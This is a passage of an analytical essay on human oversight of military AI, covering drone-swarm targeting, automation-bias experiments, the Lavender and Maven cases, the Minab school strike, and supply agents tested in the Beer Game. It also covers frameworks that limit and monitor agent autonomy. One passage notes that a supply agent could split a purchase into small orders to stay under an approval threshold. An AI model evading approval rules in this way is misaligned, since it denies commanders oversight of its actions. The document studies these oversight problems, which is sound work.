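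A better solution is to add a second person who only judges targets, as in Scharre's proposal to divide the work. At 30 seconds per judgment and a 70 per cent load, that person could judge 336 sightings in four hours, though this calculation doesn't show whether such quick judgments would be good. The two would have to coordinate, but a crew of two for 40 drones would still have far fewer people per drone than any crew in Ukraine needs today. Supporters of approval can therefore accept large swarms if they let more than one person do the work.

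The evidence better fits the view that limits are enough. The operators at Fort Campbell found prepared plans easy to handle, and most of their difficulties began when they had to intervene in detail. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude that approving decisions becomes "virtually impossible" when a swarm has no central controller, and that supervising one in real time is also difficult. People can still set constraints beforehand or review the results afterwards. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also rate human involvement as low in hybrid swarms, in which a central planner sets the mission and the drones make local decisions. These ratings summarise trends in other studies and are not measurements, but they are a warning for the Pentagon, which wants swarms that keep working when the communications link is intermittent.

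None of these experiments shows that one person can watch 40 drones well enough to stop a wrong attack. To do that, the operator has to notice the drone, look at its target and recognise the mistake before the drone strikes. The research on waiting times suggests that operators often fail to notice the drone. A commander who relies on limits should therefore choose them as if nobody were watching. For example, the 300-metre rule has to protect a farmhouse even when the operator is looking at the other side of the valley.

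## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is a real decision

If an operator needs only 30 seconds to judge each possible launcher, a small crew can approve every attack by 40 drones. But this check protects the driver of a lorry mislabelled as a launcher only if the operator notices the software's mistake and refuses the attack. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce approval to a formality. That would undermine the first view and weaken any plan that relies on an operator to stop a wrong attack.

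### What an operator needs in order to refuse

Suppose the orchestrator shows the battalion's operator a cropped picture labelled "launcher, 92 per cent", with buttons to approve or refuse the attack. The operator needs enough time to study the picture, and information that the software did not choose. If the software crops a farmhouse out of the picture, a careful operator is as likely to approve the attack as a careless one. A map of buildings, another drone's camera or a call to a nearby patrol could reveal the farmhouse.

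The operator must also be able to refuse without penalty. An operator who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will soon learn to approve. Hegseth's "risk of inaction" order puts similar pressure on officials. Over a long period, there should be some refusals. No recognition software is always right, so an operator who has approved 5,000 recommendations in a row has probably approved some mistakes.

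Longo (2026) describes similar conditions for rescue drones in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for a Dutch project on swarms for soldiers and emergency services. Longo argues that a nominal supervisor is not enough and, drawing on earlier work, says that effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

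Longo also wants displays to show conflicting data and uncertainty instead of combining them into one score or colour. In one study, software that estimated heart rates from drone video failed in a third of recordings, so a screen that presented every casualty's heart rate as certain would mislead a rescuer. Longo reviews existing research and concentrates on disasters, so the report gives good reasons for these conditions but does not measure how much each one matters.

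### A thousand recommendations, fifty of them wrong

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. The review takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. If the reviewer catches a third of the errors, 33 or 34 wrong targets get through:

wrong approvals = wrong recommendations × (1 − share of errors caught)

The review has prevented 16 or 17 wrong attacks, which is well worth five and a half hours. But a person has now approved every target on the list, including the wrong ones. The result changes with the time per target and the share of errors caught, for which the table uses invented figures:

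| Time per target | Total time | Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes | One tenth | 45 |
| 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | One third | 33 or 34 |
| 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes | 60 per cent | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours 20 minutes | 90 per cent | 5 |
| 5 minutes, with an out-of-date picture | 83 hours 20 minutes | One third | 33 or 34 |

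Spending five minutes on each target would take one person more than ten eight-hour shifts, and would catch no additional errors if the picture did not show what was wrong. A second reviewer with a different source of information might be a better use of the time. If that person spent 20 seconds on each remaining target and caught a third of the remaining errors, about 22 wrong targets would get through, and the two reviews would take 11 hours in total.

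### Experiments on automation bias

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how readily the reviewer defers to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested.

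Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. Some of the advice was right, so these rates measure reliance more directly than error. Still, they suggest that a short course on the orchestrator could leave operators more trusting than no course at all.

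Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

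Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians. They also got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, although the estimates adjust for this.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that distrust of algorithms was more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because the cadets' 516 trials seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524).

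If the battalion's operator accepted 8 per cent of wrong recommendations, only four of the 50 in the example would get through. But the cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator usually sees the software's label first. The 8 per cent also leaves out cadets whose first answer was already wrong and was then confirmed by bad advice. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook something because the software has not flagged it, as an operator might overlook a farmhouse. The battalion could have its operator answer first too, by hiding the label until the operator has classified the object. This would take longer, but Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective remedies make people check the machine's output independently.

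### The Patriot shootings and Iran Air Flight 655

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft had not answered the signal that identifies friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

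Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the sequence, and units habitually defaulted to the automated settings. The British case shows how weak a formal power to refuse can be. The crew could have held fire, but they had little time, their main source of information was the machine that had made the mistake, and they thought a missile was coming towards them.

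People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An armed force that wants to know whether its operators exercise judgment therefore has to count rejections of good information as well as wrong approvals.

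### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

The best-known allegation of routine approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean up to 3,700 people wrongly marked.

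The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of decisions made within seconds was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

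Outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts' approvals were real decisions without records of how long they spent on each case and how often they refused. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the commander's choice of confidence level, made before any analyst opened a file. A commander who accepts a lower level adds wrong names to the list, and a reviewer who catches only some of the errors will then approve more of them.

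### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a U.S. Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team saves labor but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

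There is good evidence that Maven played a large part in the 2026 war with Iran. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The first day's total averages more than one target every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people were working at once and had prepared some of the targets years earlier.

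On that first day, 28 February, missiles hit the school in Minab that American forces had mislabelled as a military facility. UN-backed investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). They counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings, so accounts of the cause depend mostly on unnamed officials.

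The outdated data behind the strike reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Intelligence officers are expected to check older records against other imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report. Just Security writes that officers reportedly prepared the coordinates without doing so.

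Maven's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision.

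Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports instead that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed the analysts who built the target lists and missed changes in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti adds that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

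Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have left the wrong label in the records, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and a person may then have approved it. No published account establishes how long that person spent reviewing it or what the screen showed. But a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the agency's records would have found a match, because both contained the same error.

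Better information was easy to find. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school, and The Decoder reports that the military had missed a note identifying it as a school. Minab is therefore stronger evidence for giving reviewers an independent source of information than for giving them more time.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the software checks targets against current maps and recent imagery, but if it relied on the old records, it would only repeat their errors faster.

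### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Approval can become routine even when nobody intends it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe an imaginary system that keeps reassigning tasks as the status of units changes. Its output determines how many items each officer has to monitor, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are most intense.

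Approval rates in such a system rise because the system becomes more reliable, which gives officers less cause to refuse, and because approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues call the result a "rubber stamp" because once officers approve almost everything, the system in effect makes the decisions. They therefore want armed forces to measure how often operators refuse and to record why. The reasons point to different remedies. If operators often write "wrong vehicle", engineers should retrain the recognition software, but if they write "no time to check", the unit needs more people.

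The number of refusals cannot reveal by itself whether approval has become a habit, because a good system also earns few refusals. Two headquarters could have the same refusal rate for opposite reasons:

| | Reliable system, attentive reviewer | Less reliable system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | All | One fifth |
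| Refusals | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 40 |

Both reviewers refuse 1 per cent of recommendations, but one approves 40 wrong targets and the other approves none. A minimum number of refusals would not help, because the inattentive reviewer could meet it by refusing recommendations at random.

Planted test cases would distinguish the attentive reviewer from the inattentive one. If each headquarters mixed 100 recommendations it knew to be wrong in with the real ones, the attentive reviewer would refuse all of them and the inattentive one about 20. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

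The test also gives an estimate of unnoticed errors. If a reviewer catches a fifth of the planted errors and has correctly refused 10 real recommendations, then about 50 real recommendations were probably wrong (10 ÷ 0.2), and about 40 of those were approved. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Some of the planted errors should therefore resemble Minab, with a picture and a label that agree and a separate source that contradicts both.

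A headquarters would need to plant a fair number of errors, because a reviewer who catches only 86 per cent of them still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 out of 20. It would also need to plant some correct recommendations, since a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In a live mission, a software fault could send a drone to attack a planted target. Running the test in exercises would be safer, but the reviewers would need to be as busy and as tired as they would be in combat.

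### Mistakes that people make without software

Supporters of targeting software reply that people also choose wrong targets without it. Ramos's platoon fired on its own side, and the crew of the gunship at Kunduz attacked a hospital. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information than the analysts did. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warns that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

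These cases do not show that the software makes fewer mistakes. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old for this kind of software and cover only object recognition. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm had increased during the early use of military AI in Somalia, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The software did not necessarily cause the increase, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed.

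A lower error rate can also go with more wrong attacks. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer refuses 16 or 17 and approves about 983, of which about 33 (3.4 per cent) are wrong. If a team without software got 8 per cent wrong but could prepare only 100 targets in the same time, it would approve eight wrong targets. The software is better if the force would have attacked all those places anyway, and worse if it attacks most of them only because the software made it easy.

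An armed force could test the reply by giving the same cases to two teams, one with the software's recommendations and one without, and comparing how often each team wrongly approves or wrongly refuses and how long it takes. The force would also need to check what its real attacks had hit. Lewis considers this check more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because a force that never checks cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

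## Which decisions in automated supply need a person

A wrong supply decision rarely looks dangerous to the person who approves it. If a crate of batteries goes to the wrong battalion, the harm may appear only days later, when drones that should be watching a road can't fly. Supply software also makes far more decisions than people can review, so an army has to choose the few that a person must make.

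### From a forecast to a delivery

In automated supply, software forecasts how much a unit will use, reorders when stocks run low, divides deliveries among units, chooses a route and sends a vehicle, which may have no driver.

The simplest forecast is an average of recent use, which takes no account of plans. Suppose a brigade uses 120 drone batteries a day, most of them lost with their drones, and is going to cross a river on Thursday. An officer has to either tell the software to expect higher use or give it access to the plan, and giving it access creates one more place from which the plan could leak.

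The software reorders when the stock, including batteries already on their way, falls to a fixed level:

reorder point = daily use × delivery time + safety factor × daily deviation × √delivery time

Delivery takes four days, and the brigade will use about 480 batteries in that time. Daily use typically differs from the average by 30 batteries. Over four days the typical difference is only 60 (30 × √4), because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Multiplying this by a safety factor of 1.65 gives 99 extra batteries, enough for about a 95 per cent chance that the stock will last until the delivery. The reorder point is 480 + 99 = 579 batteries.

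Setting the safety factor is a decision about risk, even though it looks like a technical setting. Raising it to 2.33 would increase the chance of not running out before resupply to 99 per cent and the reorder point to 620. The 41 extra batteries would take up space on a lorry, and another brigade might need them more. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders decide which risks to accept, so a commander should choose this number or at least know what it is.

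The formula also makes two assumptions that often fail in war. One is that a busy day does not make the next day busier. In an offensive, heavy use may continue all week, and if use on all four days rose and fell together, the brigade would need a reorder point of 678. The other is that delivery takes four days. If the enemy destroys a bridge and the detour adds two days, 579 batteries will run out before the fifth day ends. Software that learns from past use will adjust only after the shortage has begun, but a planner who expects an offensive can change the settings beforehand.

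Dividing the stock between units is the hardest step. The other two, routing and delivery, resemble the movement of a swarm. Routing software compares journey time, fuel and danger, and a commander can limit its choice, for example by excluding a road through a village where a convoy might draw fire. An uncrewed vehicle then makes the delivery, and a commander may accept a more dangerous road because no driver is at risk. But a driver can notice that the receiving unit has moved, or report that half the load is wet.

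### Two battalions and 300 batteries

Suppose that only 300 batteries arrive. The battalion searching for rocket launchers needs 200 for the next day, and so does a second battalion that is guarding a road. Neither can fly its mission with fewer than 160. The orchestrator divides the stock using a priority weight for each battalion:

| Rule | First battalion | Second battalion | Who can fly |
|---|---|---|---|
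| Equal shares | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| Shares in proportion to weights of 60 and 40 | 180 | 120 | First |
| Highest weight served first, weights of 51 and 49 | 200 | 100 | First |
| Highest weight served first, weights of 49 and 51 | 100 | 200 | Second |

Equal shares ground both battalions, even though they seem fair. If the software serves the highest weight first, a two-point change in weight decides which battalion can fight. Someone may have set those weights weeks earlier, before anyone knew about the launchers or the road.

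Armies have long dealt with ammunition shortages by showing commanders the shortfall in advance. Tactical commanders state the rate at which they need to fire. Planners then work out the controlled supply rate, which *Computing Controlled Supply Rate*, a U.S. Army training text, defines as the consumption that the available ammunition, transport and facilities can support. They usually express it in rounds per weapon per day. If commanders ask for 100 rounds per gun and the supply system can support 60, they can change the plan before the battle. An orchestrator that fills requests until the stock runs out would not give them that warning.

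American doctrine reserves some of these decisions for senior people. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023), only a combatant commander may direct the transfer of supplies from one armed service to another within a joint force. A combatant commander leads the US forces in a region or for a worldwide function such as transport. The commander should record what each service gave up. In a crisis or war, the commander can use all the supplies of the forces assigned to the command. If several combatant commanders compete for the same resources, the Secretary of Defense decides between them.

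These rules depend on the kind of decision, not its size, so moving one crate from the Army to the Marines needs the same authority as moving a thousand. They do not settle how that authority applies when software makes the transfers. A combatant commander who approved the software's weights in January could claim to have directed every later transfer, even without knowing about any of them. The rules also do not cover transfers between two battalions in the same brigade, where the brigade commander sets priorities.

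Supplies and plans affect each other. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on sustainment notes that knowing where forces and supplies are informs decisions about the concept of an operation, its risks, and where to move forces and resources. In the launcher mission, a battalion sent 160 batteries instead of 200 can still fly, but it has fewer drones to spare for a second look at a suspected launcher, which can make it harder to tell a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes.

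### What armed forces use now

Armed forces have automated only parts of this chain. Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first. The US Air Force uses a system called PANDA for this, and in May 2025 it raised the contract's ceiling to $450 million. The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages supplies for all the American services, has used machine learning to forecast demand and find unreliable suppliers.

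Small drones and ground robots have begun to carry supplies on the last part of the journey. The US Marine Corps' TRV-150 cargo drone can carry about 68 kg for roughly 14 km along a route that a Marine enters beforehand. In Ukraine, ground robots carry ammunition and food to the front and bring back wounded soldiers, mostly with a person steering remotely. Software does not decide which unit gets the load in either case.

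Auditors have found weaknesses that better algorithms would not fix. In December 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the American services had made limited progress on predictive maintenance and did not consistently measure whether it worked, although Pentagon policy had called for it for well over a decade. In May 2023 the same office reported that contractors had recorded the loss of more than a million F-35 spare parts, worth over 85 million dollars, since 2018. The fighter programme's managers had reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of the losses, and a forecast based on such records would start from the wrong stock figures.

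### How small changes grow along a chain

Even with accurate records, a supply chain can turn a small change in use into large swings in orders. Suppose that a battalion, a brigade and a depot each keep one day's stock, and that each assumes the latest order it received will be the new normal. When use rises from 120 batteries a day to 132, the battalion orders 132 to replace them and 12 more to raise its own stock. The brigade receives an order for 144 and does the same:

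| | Before | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries used | 120 | 132 | 132 |
| Battalion orders from brigade | 120 | 144 | 132 |
| Brigade orders from depot | 120 | 168 | 120 |
| Depot orders from factory | 120 | 216 | 72 |

A 10 per cent rise in use at the front has become an 80 per cent rise in orders at the factory. The next day use stays the same, but orders to the factory fall by two-thirds because the brigade and the depot have more stock than they now want. Logisticians call this the bullwhip effect. Delivery delays make it worse, since a unit that forgets what is already on its way will order it again. Each order in the table looks reasonable, so an officer approving them one by one would have little reason to refuse any. Someone who could see the whole chain would notice that the factory was reacting to a change of 12 batteries.

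### AI agents in the Beer Game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, an exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. They pay for surplus stock and for unfilled orders. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks.

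In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with AI agents and ran a 25-week game 30 times for each setup. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Students are a fair comparison because earlier research found that experienced managers get similar results in this game.

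The best agents ran on Qwen-3 4B, a Chinese model small enough for a laptop. Their costs were 77 per cent lower than the student teams' with no adjustments, and 80 per cent lower with spending limits and better information. Agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than the students' without adjustments. Older models had roughly double the students' costs, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

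More information did not always help. Costs fell for all the models when a central program gave every agent that week's customer demand. When the program added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. An army should therefore test which data its agents can use effectively before giving them access to all of it.

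The averages also conceal some very expensive games:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained for the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was about 6,000 to 7,000, so GPT-5 mini and Llama had higher costs in their worst games than a typical human team did.

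Customers bought the same amounts in every game, yet the agents' orders differed between games. The differences were small at the retailer and large at the factory, and they grew over the weeks. They remained even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents themselves had caused the instability, which Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip. Asking the model 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not remove it, because the answers shared the same faults, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods in transit. By the same reasoning, an officer gains little by asking a second copy of a supply agent to check the first.

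Long and colleagues cut the average cost by 40 per cent and halved the relative variation by training one model on the results of the whole chain and using copies of it in all four positions. But when each agent trained only on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. An army that lets each battalion tune a supply agent to prevent its own shortages could have the same problem.

The other remedy was a spending limit, which needs no training. For Qwen-3 4B, it reduced the average cost by about 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent, and lowered the relative variation from 26 to 12 per cent. But a limit can block a necessary order. If a brigade's agent may order at most twice the normal 120 batteries a day, and an offensive raises use to 360, the brigade will be 120 short every day. A military limit should therefore alert a person instead of silently reducing the order.

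The game has one product, a single line of suppliers and no enemy. A shortage in the game adds costs only until a later delivery fills it, whereas a battalion that runs out of batteries during an attack may be defeated before more arrive. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, the experiment gives a strong reason to judge supply agents by their worst runs as well as their average ones.

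### Inflated and false demand

People can distort the data as well. Long and colleagues list rationing among the established causes of the bullwhip effect, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need. Suppose the two battalions know the depot can fill 75 per cent of requests, so each asks for 267 batteries to get the 200 it needs. The depot has only 300, so each gets 150, the same as if both had asked for 200. But the software has recorded demand for 534 batteries when the real need was 400, so its next forecast will be too high.

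An enemy who could alter the data might do more damage by making demand look low. If the records showed the brigade using 90 batteries a day instead of 120, the reorder point would fall from 579 to 459. At the true rate of use, 459 batteries last less than four days, so the brigade would usually run out before the delivery arrived. No order would look suspicious, and every calculation would be correct for the data. Inflated demand figures would instead draw stock away from units that need it.

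The best protection against errors in supply records is a second source that does not depend on them. As with the school in Minab, checking the forecast against the records behind it would not reveal an error in them. Software can compare reported use with flight records, since drones that made 300 flights cannot have used only a handful of batteries. Soldiers can count what is on the shelves, and a supply officer can call a battalion whose reported use has suddenly changed.

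### Approving orders, setting thresholds and auditing

An army can have a person approve every order, approve only the expensive ones, or set the rules and audit the results. Suppose that a division's software places 2,000 orders a day, 40 of them above 10,000 dollars, and that a person needs 30 seconds to check one:

| Arrangement | Orders checked | Time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
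| Approve every order | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | Approval is likely to become a habit |
| Approve orders above 10,000 dollars | 40 | 20 minutes | Cheap but essential items go unchecked |
| Set rules and audit a sample | 100, afterwards | 50 minutes | The harm may come before the audit |

Approving every order would take two people a full day each, and most of the orders would be for items like socks and printer paper. A price threshold for approval is attractive because companies and governments already use one to control spending, but it reflects only the price of a mistaken order, not its effect on a mission.

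Suppose the battalion orders 50 connectors for its battery chargers at 4 dollars each, and the software postpones the order to make room for tyres worth 15,000 dollars. A person approves the tyres, but nobody reviews the 200-dollar order for connectors. A few days later the chargers have failed and 40 drones are grounded. The missing F-35 parts illustrate the same problem, since they were worth about 85 dollars each on average. An agent can also stay under a threshold by dividing one large purchase into ten small ones, even if nobody designed it to evade the rule.

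Both forms of approval also apply only to orders the software has generated. If it never orders the connectors, nobody has anything to approve, which would benefit the enemy who makes demand look low.

A better threshold would be based on consequences. The software could alert a person whenever a unit would run out of an essential item before more could arrive. If the battalion had three days' worth of connectors left and delivery took four, the software would alert an officer even if no one had placed an order. Mechanics and operators would have to list the essential items, and they would miss some. An audit could improve the list by reviewing every mission that a missing part stopped.

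Rules and audits are enough for most reorders, because a few surplus batteries do little harm. A person should decide who gets supplies when stock is too short for every unit and the choice will stop one unit's mission. Such decisions are rare enough that the person has time to think and to ask each unit what would happen if it went without.

### Setting an agent's autonomy in advance

Two frameworks from 2026 offer ways to write such rules down and monitor them. In Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, a file fixes what the agents may do before they start. It lists the tools and data each agent may use, its budget, and where human approval is mandatory, where the agent may ask for it, and where it is unnecessary. Separate software checks each action and chooses one of four outcomes, which might work like this for batteries:

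- Allow: the agent reorders 480 batteries from the usual depot.
- Modify: the agent's order to an outside supplier includes the unit's position, and the software deletes it.
- Block: the agent tries to buy from a supplier that the army has banned.
- Escalate to a person: the agent wants to move 100 batteries from one battalion to another.

The agents cannot widen these limits themselves, because changing the file requires separate authorisation. The software also records every action it checks, which gives auditors a better record than the agent's own account. But it can enforce only written rules. It would escalate the transfer between battalions but could not assess whether the transfer was wise.

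Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a way to measure how independently an agent works in practice:

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent set for itself, and the consultation rate is the share on which it asked someone. The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that set itself 60 of 100 tasks and consulted a person on 10 would score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.75. If the score rose to 0.9 over a month, a supply officer would know that the agent had begun to act more independently, even if nobody had changed its instructions. The score does not reflect which tasks the agent asked about, so asking about ten orders for paper would have the same effect on it as asking about ten transfers between battalions.

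Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of a ten-week Beer Game. They gave one agent at a time instructions for one of five levels of autonomy, from one where the user is in charge of everything to one where the user only observes. Higher autonomy scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The differences for the factory and the wholesaler could have been due to chance. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that the agent closest to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. In an army, the equivalent would be the supply agents closest to the fighting.

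The experiment cannot support that suggestion, because the simulated human approved every request. Any difference in costs came from how the instructions changed the agents' behaviour, not from human judgment. Luo and Leon-Garcia also used an automatic approver when they ran three test applications 50 times each. Both methods can therefore record that an agent asked for approval, but neither test shows whether asking improved the decision. An army could find out by running the same supply exercise with real logistics officers and planting some bad transfers.

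The agents in the 240 runs also fell far short of their instructions, which set a service level of at least 95 per cent. The retailer averaged 29 per cent. Much of the shortfall probably came from the game itself, in which an order took at least four weeks to arrive. Even so, measuring how autonomously the agents acted does not show how well they managed supply.

### Whether weapons rules should cover supply

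Supply software can determine which attacks are possible, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The best argument for including it is that the precautions an attacker can take to protect civilians depend partly on what is in stock. If the software sends all the guided shells to one battalion, another may have to choose between firing unguided shells near a village and not firing at all. Villagers may then be harmed because of a priority weight in the software that nobody reviewed for its effect on civilians.

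However, an officer still decides whether to fire the unguided shells and remains responsible for that choice. Supply software also handles mostly harmless goods, so reviewing all of it, as Bondar and Mande's broadest wording would require, would waste senior officials' time. The senior review is a poor way to catch a bad priority weight because it happens before a unit receives the system, while commanders may change the weights every day.

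A rule in logistics doctrine would suit the problem better. It could require a named commander to set supply priorities among units in combat, with an expiry date so that the software does not keep using outdated priorities. When a shortage forces a choice, the software should show that commander which missions each option would stop. For guided weapons, it should also show which units would be left with only less precise weapons.

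When one orchestrator manages both batteries and attacks, however, as in the 40-drone mission, recalling a drone for a new battery can make the operator lose sight of a target. Officials who review that swarm as a weapon should therefore test the battery rules too, including what happens when several drones run low on power while the operator is deciding whether to attack.

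## What happens to oversight when AI agents do the orchestrating

Officials can test how battery rules affect attacks if someone has written them down. Fixed software assigns tasks by rules that engineers chose and can read when something goes wrong. An AI agent in the same role interprets the order, chooses which sensors and databases to consult, writes the plan, and may give parts of the work to other agents.

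In the battalion's mission, a person would have to turn "keep rockets off the river bridge" into target values and search areas for fixed software. An agent could do this itself. It might read the brigade's messages, conclude that the crossing is running late, and send ten drones to watch the road that launchers are most likely to use. A good staff officer would do the same, which is why armed forces want agents. But an operator reviewing the plan must then check how the agent interpreted the order and which sources it chose, as well as the drone assignments.

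Errors can also build up, because each step depends on the ones before it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself will complete a 50-step plan without error only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon is developing such agents for its commanders. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (25 June 2026), Agent Network will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office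 but kept its mission and programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

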